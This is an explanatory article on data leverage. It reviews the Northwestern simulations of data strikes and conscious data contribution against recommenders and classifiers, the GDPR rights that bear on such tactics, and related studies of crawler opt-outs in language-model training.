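# The Northwestern studies of data strikes and conscious data contribution, and Hanlin Li's part in them

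## Why users' data might give them power over technology companies

Data leverage is the power that people have over an organisation because its technology depends on data they produce. Search engines rank pages partly by what earlier users clicked on, and shops and film services use millions of past ratings, purchases and views to choose what to suggest. Researchers in this area call activities like clicking, rating, writing and moderating *data labor*, whether or not anyone pays for them. If enough people stopped doing this work for a company, or did it for someone else, the company's technology might get worse relative to its rivals'. The company might then have a reason to offer concessions, such as a better privacy policy or a share of its profits.

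Two Northwestern University studies used simulations to try to measure this power. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated users withdrawing their data from a film recommender. In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* (2021), Vincent and Hecht simulated users giving their data to a smaller competitor. Vincent was a doctoral student at the time and Hecht was his advisor. Sen worked at Macalester College.

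Hanlin Li did not co-author either simulation study. She was a doctoral student alongside Vincent in the People, Space, and Algorithms Research Group, according to Northwestern University's *What if we could check Big Tech?*, and she took part in discussions that helped develop the 2021 paper's ideas, according to its acknowledgements. Her own work covered protest by technology users and data leverage more broadly.

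### How software learns from many people's data

A recommender system predicts which items a user will like from that user's and other people's past behaviour. A film recommender's data can be arranged in a table with a row for every user, a column for every film, and a star rating wherever a user has rated a film. Almost all the cells are blank, and the software estimates the missing ratings. One older method compares the columns. If people who rated one film highly also tended to rate another highly, the software suggests the second film to anyone who liked the first. A later method, matrix factorization, gives every user and every film a short list of numbers. One number in a film's list might end up tracking how violent the film is, and the matching number in a user's list how much that user enjoys violence, although nobody labels them that way. To predict a rating, the software multiplies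 each of the user's numbers by the film's matching number, adds up the results, and adjusts for how generous the user is and how well liked the film is. Training adjusts all these numbers a little at a time until the predictions come close to the actual ratings.

Each rating therefore improves both the estimate of one person's taste and the numbers for the film, which the software uses for everybody. When a user withdraws her ratings, the company can no longer personalise her list and has to show her what it would show a stranger, for instance the films with the best average rating. Everyone else gets predictions based on slightly less evidence.

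A classifier, which sorts items into categories, usually isn't personalized. To train one that separates toxic comments from harmless ones, engineers start with comments that people have labelled, and the software adjusts its numbers until its output matches the labels. Someone who contributed a thousand labels gets the same service as someone who contributed none, so withdrawing labels can hurt the company only by lowering the classifier's accuracy for all users.

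The accuracy of recommendations matters commercially. Vincent and colleagues cite a report by the consulting firm McKinsey estimating that recommendations account for 35% of purchases on Amazon and 70% of views on Netflix.

### Why the first data count most

Researchers plot a learning curve to find out how much data a task needs. They train a model on a random fraction of the data, test it on examples they held back, and repeat with other fractions. Vincent and Hecht point to such studies of machine translation, deep learning, decision trees and recommenders, among others. On any single task the curve climbs at first and then flattens, which is called the diminishing returns of data. This probably happens because later data mostly repeats earlier data. In a film recommender, for example, the first ratings show which films are popular and which appeal to the same people, and most later ratings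 confirm it.

An invented example shows what follows for a protest. Suppose that a film service holds *n* ratings, and that the percentage of cases in which it correctly predicts whether a user will like a film is

accuracy = 50 + 40 × *n* / (*n* + 60,000).

With no ratings the service does no better than a coin toss, and with an endless supply it approaches 90%. In between, the made-up formula gives these values:

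| Ratings held (invented) | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 55.7% |
| 110,000 | 75.9% |
| 500,000 | 85.7% |
| 900,000 | 87.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.7% |

A large company with a million ratings loses 10% of them, and its accuracy drops from 87.7% to 87.5%. Hardly anyone would notice. If the protesters give the same 100,000 ratings to a start-up that had only 10,000, the start-up goes from 55.7% to 75.9%. Even if the large company lost half its ratings, it would give up only two points. (The example ignores the strikers' own recommendations, which get worse for a different reason, as explained above.)

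Vincent and Hecht turned from withholding data to giving it away in large part because a small donation can help a competitor more than a small strike hurts a large company. The competitor is on the steep part of its curve, where a little data changes performance a lot, while the large company is on the flat part. The size of this difference depends on the shape of the curve, which varies from task to task, so measuring it takes experiments on real datasets.

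### From unpaid data to the idea of a strike

The idea that users might strike came from economics and social criticism before computer scientists tested it. In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, the technologist Jaron Lanier criticised the exchange of free data for free services. In 2018 he developed the point with Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and two other co-authors in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, which contrasted two views of data. One treats data as capital, a by-product of consumption that firms may collect and keep. The other treats data as labor, which means that the people who produce data should receive the main benefit, and that paying them might improve the data's quality and quantity.

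They argue that the first attitude prevails partly because users are used to free services, and partly because the largest platforms have monopsony power. As dominant buyers of data, these platforms can hold down the price they pay, in this case to almost nothing. They saw three possible checks on this power: competition, government regulation, and a "data labor union". The union would control the platform's access to its members' data and could cut it off if bargaining failed.

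Posner, a law professor, and Weyl, an economist who also co-wrote the data-as-labor paper, described such a union in more detail in *Radical Markets* (2018). It would recruit members by promising them higher payments for their data, and once it had enough of them, it would threaten Facebook or Google with a strike. It might ask members to stay away for a day, or it could have them reach their accounts through its own platform so that it could enforce the strike electronically. Because the strikers would also be customers, the company would lose advertising revenue as well as data. Posner and Weyl compare this to car workers who stop production and also refuse to buy the cars.

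They also suggested that a union might share its members' data among many companies to weaken the dominant ones, which is close to what Vincent and Hecht later simulated. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues were less hopeful about small firms. Because data has economies of scale, they doubted that a small company could succeed without a significant partnership with a dominant one.

The same authors questioned how far the flat learning curve applies. They accepted that the value of extra data eventually falls steeply when the aim is to estimate one fixed thing. But a company with more data can also take on harder tasks that it could not attempt before, and those may be worth more, so returns across the whole business might fall slowly or even rise. This seems a fair objection to any estimate based on one task at a time, as both Northwestern simulations are. If it holds, protesters' data would be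 more valuable to the large company, but a small one would also find it harder to catch up.

The sociologist Antonio Casilli doubted that strikes would happen at all. His *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) examined the calls for Facebook strikes after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. Most of the calls came from journalists or anonymous individuals with no organised community behind them. Earlier campaigns had done better by other means. A petition with 50,000 signatures helped to end Beacon, a Facebook advertising programme introduced in 2007, and a mobilisation in India led the telecoms regulator to ban Facebook's Free Basics service in 2016. Casilli quoted the data-union proposal as an example of a romantic view of strikes. He considered strikes costly and hard to coordinate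 compared with lobbying and litigation.

The simulations take the number of participants as given and calculate the effect, so they do not answer his point. They could, however, be used to estimate how many participants an action would need. Vincent and colleagues observed that organisers had no guidance on this when the work began, or on which services were most vulnerable and whether a data strike could work at all. Their paper and its successor offered the first estimates. In his doctoral dissertation, *Data Leverage*, Vincent (2022) adds that simulation can also show when an action would achieve too little to justify its drawbacks.

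### Strike, boycott and conscious data contribution

Posner and Weyl's strike was also a boycott. Vincent and colleagues separated the two, since a person can do one without the other.

In a *data strike*, a group withholds or deletes its data to make a company's technology work worse. Members may keep using the service. For example, a shopper might keep buying from an online store but browse in private windows and never rate a product.

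In a *boycott*, a group stops using the service altogether. People who boycott YouTube watch no advertisements and leave no views, likes or comments for its software to learn from. Such a boycott therefore includes a data strike, and the 2019 study simulates it that way.

A boycott reduces a company's revenue because participants stop buying from it or seeing its advertisements. If many of them leave, the company may also lose economies of scale. A data strike makes the company's recommendations worse, which can directly reduce sales and eventually drive other users away. A strike is also easier to join. Vincent and colleagues stress that someone who cannot afford an alternative to a cheap online service could still take part, which is rarely true of a boycott.

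In *conscious data contribution*, or CDC, a group gives its data to a competitor of the company it is protesting against. In an example from Northwestern University, a group downloads its browsing history and gives it to a start-up, which uses it to train a rival product. Members may also delete the data from the first company, but they do not have to. Economists call data "nonrival" because several firms can use the same records at once. A person who gives a start-up a copy of her ratings still has them, and so does the company that first collected them.

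Vincent and Hecht compare CDC to a "buycott", in which consumers reward a company they approve of by buying from it. They acknowledge that CDC needs a competitor, so where a company has a monopoly, a data strike may be the only option of the two.

### Deleting and moving data under European law

Both tactics are easier if people have legal rights over their data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, includes two relevant rights.

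Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased if one of six grounds applies. These include that the company no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, or that the person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. The company can refuse under five exceptions, which include freedom of expression, scientific research and the defence of legal claims. Disliking a company's conduct is not a ground in itself, so a striker would have to base the request on one of the six.

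Organisations also vary in how well they delete data. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, drew on answers from 764 organisations and rated their overall compliance as "average". Some had trouble deleting data from back-ups, and others used inefficient anonymisation techniques instead of deleting data. Even good anonymisation could defeat the purpose of a data strike, since a rating without a name attached may still be useful for training.

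Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain their data in a reusable format and pass them to another organisation. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *The right to data portability (Article 20 of the GDPR)*, the right covers only data the person supplied, and only where a company processes them by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. Using the right must not affect the rights and freedoms of others. People can also have one company send the data directly to another where this is technically feasible, according to the text reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 20 GDPR Right to data portability*. They keep their right to erasure, so they can in principle both transfer their data and have them deleted. Some companies offer exports voluntarily, as Google does with Takeout.

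Deletion is also a weak tactic because it doesn't change a model that has already been trained. Training adjusts the model's numbers to fit the data, so if a company erases a striker's ratings from its database but keeps the old model, those ratings still influence other users' recommendations. The striker's own recommendations may get worse at once, because the company no longer has a history to personalise them with, but other users' recommendations start to get worse only when the company retrains the model without the deleted ratings. Vincent and Hecht therefore say that their deletion results apply to a world in which companies have to retrain regularly.

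Regulators can sometimes make a company delete a model as well as the data used to train it. In a case reported in January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required a photo-storage company to delete its facial recognition data and the model it had trained on that data. In Europe, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that where a company processed personal data unlawfully to build a model, an authority may order it to erase the data concerned or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. In judging proportionality, the authority may consider whether retraining the model would correct the violation. These orders follow a finding that the company broke the law, so it is doubtful that they would help strikers against a company that trained its model lawfully and then received many deletion requests.

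Conscious data contribution (CDC) avoids this problem because a competitor that receives new data has an incentive to train on them. Vincent and Hecht consider CDC the more realistic tactic in the short term, partly because it depends less on regulators.

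## The 2019 simulation of data strikes against a film recommender

Vincent and colleagues assumed that the simulated company would delete protesters' ratings on request and retrain its recommender without them. They described two direct ways a protest could reduce revenue (worse recommendations and the loss of boycotters' purchases) and two indirect ways (other users leaving and lost economies of scale).

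The researchers had no sales figures and could not watch users react over time, so they measured only the direct effects, the drop in recommendation quality and the loss of the boycotters' activity. They therefore describe their results as a lower bound. That seems fair as long as a small loss of accuracy does reduce sales, which the simulation could not test.

### Simulating the protests

The simulation used two datasets of ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation website whose data researchers have used for decades. The smaller holds 1 million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, who also reported their gender, age group and occupation. The larger holds 20 million ratings but no personal details. The recommender used singular value decomposition (SVD), a form of matrix factorization. On the smaller dataset, the researchers also tried the older method of comparing films' columns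 of ratings, and strikes had similar effects.

For each run, they removed all the ratings of a randomly chosen group of users from the training data and trained the recommender on the rest. They used 16 group sizes, from 0.01% to 99% of users. Because results could depend on which users were picked, they ran each size 250 times on the smaller dataset and 40 times on the larger one, with a new group each time.

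They then tested the recommender on ratings it had not seen in training. Users outside the protest got personalized predictions from the retrained model. Strikers used the service like guests without an account, so the recommender ranked films for them by average rating. Boycotters had left the service, so they got no recommendations.

The simulated protesters always withheld their entire history. Deleting only part of it might achieve little. Vincent and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wen and others in which users could hide some of their history without getting worse recommendations, and sometimes got better ones.

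### Counting surfaced hits

Most accuracy measures cover only the people who receive recommendations. If 80% of users boycotted a service, such a measure would show how well it served the other 20% and ignore the lost customers. The researchers therefore introduced a measure called surfaced hits, which they calculate as follows:

1. For each user, count the test films that the user gave at least four stars. These are the user's hits.
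2. Rank the user's test films by predicted rating, and take as many from the top as the user has hits.
3. Count how many of these top films are hits. For a boycotter, count zero.
4. Add up the counts from step 3 for all users, and divide by the total number of hits, including the boycotters'.

Suppose Ana has five test films and liked three of them. The recommender's top three for her include two she liked. Ben has four test films and liked two, and both are at the top of his list. Surfaced hits are then (2 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 80%. If Ben goes on strike, he gets a list based on average ratings, which might put only one of the films he liked in the top two.

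| Invented example | Ana | Ben | Surfaced hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protest | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 80% |
| Ben strikes | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 60% |
| Ben boycotts | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 40% |

The example leaves Ana's list unchanged, although in the simulation her recommendations could get worse too.

The measure gives more weight to active users, since someone with 1,000 hits counts ten times as much as someone with 100. It also ranks only films the user chose to rate. MovieLens users tend to give high ratings, so even a random order produces many hits, which makes the difference between a good recommender and a poor one look small.

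### How much damage strikes and boycotts did

With all its data, the recommender surfaced 77.4% of hits on the smaller dataset. A boycott by 30% of users cut this to 53.9%, while a strike by 30% cut it only to 76.7%. Almost all of the boycott's effect comes from counting 30% of the hits as zero, which would lower 77.4% to about 54.2% even if no one's recommendations got worse. On both datasets, a boycott by about 20% of users did as much damage as putting everyone's films in random order.

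Vincent and colleagues still consider the strike powerful because they compare its effect with the personalization benefit, the recommender's gain over showing everyone the films with the best average rating. On the smaller dataset that benefit is only 1.4 percentage points, so a strike that lowers performance by 0.7 points removes about half of it. With 37.5% of users on strike, the recommender did no better than a method from 1999 that had all the data.

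| A strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | about 1,800 | about 41,400 |
| Personalization benefit before the strike | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Share of the benefit lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Share of the benefit lost, non-strikers only | 25.4% | 4.2% |

On the larger dataset, most of the 37.0% loss came from the strikers giving up their own personalized recommendations. If everyone benefits equally from personalization, a strike by 30% of users removes 30% of the total benefit, even if recommendations for everyone else don't get worse. Non-strikers lost only 4.2% of their benefit, and 77% of users would have to strike before non-strikers lost as much as they did on the smaller dataset. The researchers think this is probably because 20 million ratings repeat the same patterns of taste many times, so the remaining users'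 data can replace what the strikers removed.

People who strike against a large recommender therefore have little power over other customers' experience, and they hurt the company mainly by accepting a worse service themselves. That can still matter to a company that depends on recommendations to sell things to them. The 2021 study measures the effect of strikes differently and rates them lower.

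### Strikes by people with similar tastes

A strike might affect other users more if the strikers have something in common. To test this, Vincent and colleagues simulated strikes by half of all women, half of all horror fans and so on. They divided the effect on the rest of each group by the effect on all other non-strikers to get a similar-user ratio.

| Half of this group strikes | Fall in hits, rest of the group | Fall in hits, other users | Similar-user ratio |
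|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.71% | 0.64% | 1.11 |
| Women | 0.38% | 0.09% | 4.24 |
| Horror fans | 0.24% | 0.03% | 7.16 |
| Under-18s | 0.27% | 0.03% | 9.02 |

A strike by under-18s thus harmed other under-18s about nine times as much as it harmed everyone else. But high ratios come partly from very small effects outside the group. The men's strike harmed other men more than the under-18s' strike harmed other under-18s, although the men's ratio is close to 1. Results for small groups also look noisy. When half of the artists went on strike, recommendations for the other artists slightly improved.

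The authors suggest that groups with unusual tastes have higher ratios because few outsiders depend on their ratings. They measured how far each group's choice of films differed from the average user's and found a moderate correlation with the ratio (Pearson's *r* = 0.55). But a few extreme cases can produce a high Pearson correlation, and Spearman's correlation, which uses only the groups' rank order, was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The authors acknowledge that outliers such as under-18s and horror fans probably drive the result, so the explanation is plausible but poorly supported.

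The effect on non-strikers depends partly on who strikes, not only on how many ratings they withdraw. In 34 of 50 groups, the strike hurt non-strikers more than a random strike with the same number of ratings would have. The most active 10% of raters did 1.84 times the damage expected from the number of ratings they withdrew, and retired people did about half the damage expected from theirs.

Vincent and colleagues hope strikes by similar people could work even against large recommenders, where ordinary strikes barely affect non-strikers. They tested this only on the smaller dataset because the larger one has no demographic data, although they could have identified genre fans from ratings alone. Another drawback of such strikes is that women who want a company to treat women better might not want to join a protest that mostly makes the service worse for other women.

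### Do small losses of accuracy cost money?

Vincent and colleagues argue that 1.4 points of accuracy can be worth a lot, citing Netflix, where they say personalization was worth $1 billion. The figure comes from *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), by two Netflix executives, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt. As quoted in Harvard D3's *Promise and Peril for Machine Learning at Netflix*, they estimated that personalization and recommendations together save over $1 billion a year by reducing cancellations. Cancellations are one of the indirect effects that the simulation left out.

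Later research gives a better idea of how recommendations affect viewing. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the behaviour of two million Netflix users and simulated what would happen under simpler recommenders. Showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce engagement, the chance that a user watches something on a given day, by 12%, and going back to a basic version of SVD would reduce it by 4%. The model's predictions of how viewing shifts between titles matched the results of a randomized experiment fairly well.

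As a rough estimate from these figures, if Netflix showed strikers the most popular titles and each of them watched 12% less often, a strike by 30% of users would cut total engagement by about 3.6%, even if it didn't affect anyone else.

A company like Netflix would probably care about a 3.6% loss of engagement. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues describe an experiment with 8.5 million subscribers, some of whom kept an old version of the recommender for 60 days while the others got every improvement. The improvements raised viewing hours by only 0.37%. The loss would be many times larger than that gain, although the two measures are not quite the same.

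The claim that modest changes in recommendations have commercial effects is reasonably well supported, at least for Netflix, which employed or paid everyone who wrote the two papers. The link to revenue is less certain. Subscribers pay the same fee however much they watch, so a strike costs Netflix money only if it eventually leads to cancellations.

### Is a 30% strike realistic?

Vincent and colleagues call a strike by 30% of users realistic. They cite surveys in Europe and the United States in which 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted a company or deliberately bought from one for political reasons. These surveys are weak evidence that 30% of a service's users would strike, because they count people who had done either with any company. The share who join one particular campaign is likely to be far smaller.

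A boycott in September 2025 gives some idea of the difference. After Disney suspended the talk show *Jimmy Kimmel Live!*, many people threatened to cancel its streaming services. Monthly cancellation rates rose from 4% to 8% at Disney+ and from 5% to 10% at Hulu, according to TheWrap's *Disney+ and Hulu Cancellation Rates Doubled Amid Jimmy Kimmel Suspension Saga*. Even if the boycott caused the whole increase, which StreamTV Insider's *Did the Kimmel kerfuffle cause Disney+, Hulu churn to double?* questions, it involved about 4% to 5% of subscribers. More people might join a data strike because they could keep the service, but deleting their data would take effort.

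Quartz reported that if 30% of Netflix users, about 55 million subscribers, had their data deleted, the company's algorithm would "lose half its predictive power". The study never simulated Netflix. The "half" comes from the dataset of 6,040 people and refers to the loss of half the benefit of personalization. The share of hits surfaced fell only from 77.4% to 76.7%.

A 30% strike removed 37.0% of the benefit on the larger MovieLens dataset, and Netflix has over a thousand times as many users as that dataset. If the trend between the two datasets continues, the strikers in a 30% strike at Netflix would lose their personal recommendations, while everyone else's would stay almost unchanged.

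### Withholding text from language models

Language models train on far more data than film recommenders, and website owners already withhold some of it. A site can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to visit. This shows what happens when a company loses part of its training data, though it is not a data strike, because the owners mostly act separately and for their own reasons.

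Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took a large collection of educational web text and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. They trained one model on the full collection and another on the filtered one. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first model averaged 42.5 and the second 42.8, a difference too small to mean much. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the text, the average was 42.6.

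One reason may be that other sites republish the same material. After the filtering, the share of documents containing a 50-word passage from *The New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Similarly, in the larger MovieLens dataset, the remaining users' ratings could replace most of what the strikers had withdrawn.

Both models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment tested the loss of particular sources but not the effect of having less text overall. The models were also small, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Fan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result holds for larger ones.

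A Swiss project has shown that developers can build much larger models under the same restriction. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. If a site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, they removed its text from data going back to 2013, which reduced the English text by about 8% and the text in other languages by 4%. The models rivalled or beat similar ones on multilingual tests. These results don't show how much the missing text would have helped, because measuring that would require training the same models with it.

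Most websites have not opted out. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that the share with opt-outs ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. When a company that hosted sites or provided their software opted its customers out by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had an opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch the setting on themselves. Organisers might therefore achieve more by persuading one platform to change its default than by appealing to thousands of site owners.

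Withholding data seems to matter more for specialised knowledge. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it further, with and without medical sites that block crawlers. Including those sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, although a similar test with much less training showed no consistent gain.

Obscure facts may also depend on a few sites. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, dropped 30.4% of its candidate questions because the source sites had opted out. The paper noted that the answers to such niche questions might appear on very few websites, but it did not test whether models would get them wrong without those sites.

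*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) shows mathematically why a coordinated group could exploit this. In its simplified model, software memorises the answer for each type of example and guesses only when it has no examples of that type left, so deleting data has no effect until the last example of a type is gone.

Suppose there are two equally common types, and protesters can delete as many examples as one type has on average. Each type then has about a 1/2 chance of being small enough to delete completely. Uncoordinated protesters don't know the numbers and have to pick a type at random, so they succeed half the time. A coordinated group that can see the whole dataset picks the smaller type and fails only if both are too large, so it succeeds about 3/4 of the time. If the protesters succeed, the software has to guess on half of all cases, which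 raises its error rate by 1/4. The expected damage is 1/8 without coordination and 3/16 with it, or 1.5 times as much.

Cianfarani and Cohen also found in experiments with image classifiers that carefully chosen deletions did clearly more damage than random ones. Vincent and colleagues simulated random strikes, so their results may underestimate what a well-informed group could do. But such a group would need to know what is in the training data, which AI companies rarely publish.

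## The 2021 simulation of giving data to a competitor

Vincent and Hecht simulated two companies in the second study, up from one in the 2019 simulation. Large Co. starts with a full dataset, while its competitor, Small Co., has almost no data. Some of Large Co.'s users object to its conduct and prefer Small Co.'s values. They can give Small Co. a copy of their data (conscious data contribution, or CDC), delete their data from Large Co. (a data strike), or do both. As in 2019, strikers delete all their data and Large Co. then retrains its model.

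### Four tasks and seventy training runs

To see whether CDC would work beyond film ratings, Vincent and Hecht chose four tasks with obvious commercial uses. For each, they took a publicly available model that performed well and needed little enough compute to retrain many times.

| Task | Data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting film ratings (MovieLens) | 10 million ratings from 72,000 users | Root mean square error (RMSE) |
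| Recommending Pinterest items | 1.5 million interactions from 55,000 users | Hit rate |
| Sorting images into ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 training images | Accuracy |
| Detecting toxic comments | 160,000 labelled Wikipedia discussion comments | Area under the curve (AUC) |

RMSE is roughly the typical error in stars, so lower is better. For the hit rate, the researchers hid one item from each user's past interactions, mixed it with 99 random others, and counted a success if the model ranked it in the top five. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

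They simulated participation rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Each run had three steps:

1. Pick that share of users at random. The images and comments have no user names attached, so for those tasks pick that share of the items instead.
2. Train Small Co.'s model on the chosen data and test it.
3. Train Large Co.'s model on the remaining data and test it.

They did this with five random samples at each rate and averaged the results, which makes 70 training runs per task. Every run used the same model settings, taken from earlier research on the full datasets. In the main results, each company tests its model on a portion of its own data, as a real company would have to.

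### Data Leverage Power

An improvement of 0.01 stars is hard to compare with an extra point of accuracy, so Vincent and Hecht introduced a common scale, Data Leverage Power (DLP). It uses four scores: *best* (a model with all the data), *baseline* (a model with very little), and the current scores of Small Co. and Large Co. For CDC, with or without a strike,

DLP = (small − baseline) / (large − baseline).

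A value of 0 means that Small Co. is still at the baseline, and 1 means that it has caught up. In a strike without CDC, Small Co. never leaves the baseline, so this formula would always give 0. For strikes alone they therefore measure how much of its advantage Large Co. has lost:

DLP = (large − best) / (baseline − best).

In the paper's example, the baseline is 0.5 and the best score is 1.0. CDC by 10% of users raises Small Co.'s score to 0.7, so DLP is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the contributors also delete their data and Large Co.'s score drops to 0.9, DLP is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The same strike without CDC would score 0.2 by the second formula.

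Vincent and Hecht measure CDC and strikes on the same scale, which assumes that helping Small Co. and harming Large Co. are two ways of reaching the same goal. They state this assumption openly, but it is debatable. A strike makes Large Co.'s product worse whatever its customers do. CDC leaves that product unchanged, so it costs the company money only if customers move to the improved rival.

### What a small group can achieve

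The table gives the lowest tested participation rate at which CDC alone reached each level of DLP. The last column gives Small Co.'s actual score when 20% of users took part, or when 20% of the data was contributed.

| Task | DLP 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Score at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | Hit rate 0.66 |
| MovieLens | 5% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% | RMSE 0.82 |
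| Images | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Accuracy 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | AUC 0.96 |

With 5% participation, Small Co. got at least halfway to the best score on every task, and with 20% it got at least 80% of the way. The participation actually needed may be somewhat lower, because the tested rates are far apart. On MovieLens, for example, Small Co. passed both the 70% and 80% levels between 10% and 20% participation.

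In raw scores, Small Co.'s film recommender would match the best published result of 2008, and its image classifier would get about one image in six wrong. Vincent and Hecht suggest that people who feel strongly about the protest might put up with worse performance, for instance by scrolling further down a list of recommendations. They acknowledge that nobody knows what level of performance most users would accept, and that finding out would probably require companies' private data.

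### Why strikes look weaker than in 2019

Adding a strike to CDC made little difference. At 30% participation it raised DLP by at most 0.05. At 50% it added 0.09 for toxic comments and 0.03 for Pinterest.

The table above also shows how large a strike would have to be to work by itself. A Large Co. that has lost 95% of its data is in the same position as a Small Co. that has received 5%. Since 5% of the data is enough to get at least halfway to the best score, a strike would need at least 95% of users to remove half of Large Co.'s advantage, while CDC can close half the gap with 5%. Northwestern University says that a strike big enough to bring down a large search engine, for example, might be too hard to organise, but a group could still help a competitor.

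This seems to contradict the 2019 study, in which a strike by 30% of users removed 37.0% of the personalization benefit on the larger dataset. The results differ mostly because the two studies counted different users. In 2019, strikers stayed on as guests, and their worse recommendations counted against the company. In the main 2021 test, Large Co. evaluates its model on the data it still holds, which includes nothing from the strikers, so the test measures only the effect on everyone else. The 2019 study also found that effect to be small.

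Vincent and Hecht also ran a second test, using the same set of examples in every run, which neither company could see. For images and comments, where nothing is personalized, the results were nearly the same as in the first test. For the two recommenders, DLP rose in a straight line instead of rising sharply at low participation.

The reason is that most people in the fixed set have given Small Co. nothing, so it can't personalize anything for them. The Pinterest model cannot make recommendations for a stranger at all, and the researchers assigned such users a hit rate of 0.1668, which is what a company gets by showing everyone the most popular items. If 20% of users contribute and get a hit rate of 0.66, the average over all users is about

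0.2 × 0.66 + 0.8 × 0.1668 = 0.27.

That corresponds to a DLP of just under 0.2, compared with over 0.9 in the main test.

Strikes look stronger on the fixed set. If 30% of users delete their data and then use Large Co. as guests, its advantage shrinks by roughly 30%, which is close to the 2019 result. Adding such a strike to CDC by the same people would raise DLP from just under 0.3 to about 0.4.

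For recommenders, the claim that 20% of users can take a competitor 80% of the way describes the service those 20% would receive. Other people would have to supply some data of their own before they benefited from the contributors' data. Vincent and Hecht point out that a start-up could please its first supporters and still have trouble attracting anyone else. The claim is stronger for classifiers, where a new user benefits immediately.

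### How robust is the 80% figure?

DLP depends heavily on the baseline. Vincent and Hecht warn that a very weak baseline can make an action look more powerful than it is. For toxic comments, their baseline is a model trained on 1% of the data, which already has an AUC of about 0.9. The full dataset raises this only to 0.9745, according to the results they published with their code. A DLP of 0.8 therefore means an improvement in AUC from about 0.90 to 0.96. If the baseline were random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, Small Co. would have a DLP of 0.84 with only 1% of the comments and 0.97 with 20%.

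In that case the authors' choice makes CDC look harder than the alternative would. The image task may make it look easier. A model trained on 1% of the images (about 500) did no better than chance, but it used settings meant for 50,000 images. A start-up with 500 images would probably choose a more suitable model and begin from a higher baseline, leaving contributors less of the gap to close. It is therefore risky to read much into the differences between tasks.

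The headline figure also rose from 70% to 80%. In a 2020 summary of the same research, Vincent and Hecht reported that 20% participation got Small Co. 70% of the way on all four tasks. They do not explain the increase, but a change of baseline might account for it.

Another weakness is the way the simulation chooses contributors. For images and comments, "20% participation" means 20% of the items. Real people would each contribute many items, and one person's comments probably resemble each other more than randomly picked comments do, so 20% of people might provide less variety than 20% of the items. Their comments would also be unlabeled. Someone has to judge whether each comment is toxic before a company can train this kind of classifier on it, and Small Co. might have to pay for that.

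Even where the researchers could sample users, they picked them at random. Real protesters decide for themselves whether to join, and they may have a lot in common. If most of them were horror fans, Small Co. might become good at recommending horror films but stay bad at recommending other kinds. It wouldn't see this in its own tests, because the test data would come from the same fans.

The study also leaves out most of what decides whether a business succeeds. Vincent and Hecht say they did not model markets, consumer preferences or the work of organising a campaign. They chose models that are quick to train, but some other models of the period cost up to $245,000 to train, which they thought a newcomer might be unable to afford. They also thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might always be too expensive to study by repeated retraining. A competitor may also have no use for the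 data. For example, a privacy-focused company that offers no recommendations on principle would gain little from donated film ratings.

Vincent and Hecht's main reply is that Small Co. could do better than the simulation shows. Its engineers could adjust the settings for a small dataset, switch to a model that copes better with little data, or use data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing examples. They also argue that the focus on cheap models is realistic because a small company could afford them. These are reasonable answers to the technical objections, and the basic finding that a model can reach most of its full performance with a small share of the data seems solid for tasks like these. But the answers don't make it any clearer whether customers would switch to Small Co., which is what would give the protesters leverage. Vincent and Hecht suggest studying real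 campaigns, perhaps with help from the companies they target or benefit.

### When each tactic could do harm

Vincent and Hecht prefer CDC to strikes when the technology is useful to society. If patients deleted their records from a hospital's diagnostic system, doctors might miss illnesses, whereas giving copies to another hospital would not make the first one's system worse. But with CDC, a start-up might put a poor medical model into use. Vincent and Hecht propose that an outside body set minimum standards. Contributors would then have to supply enough data for the model to meet those standards before anyone relied on it.

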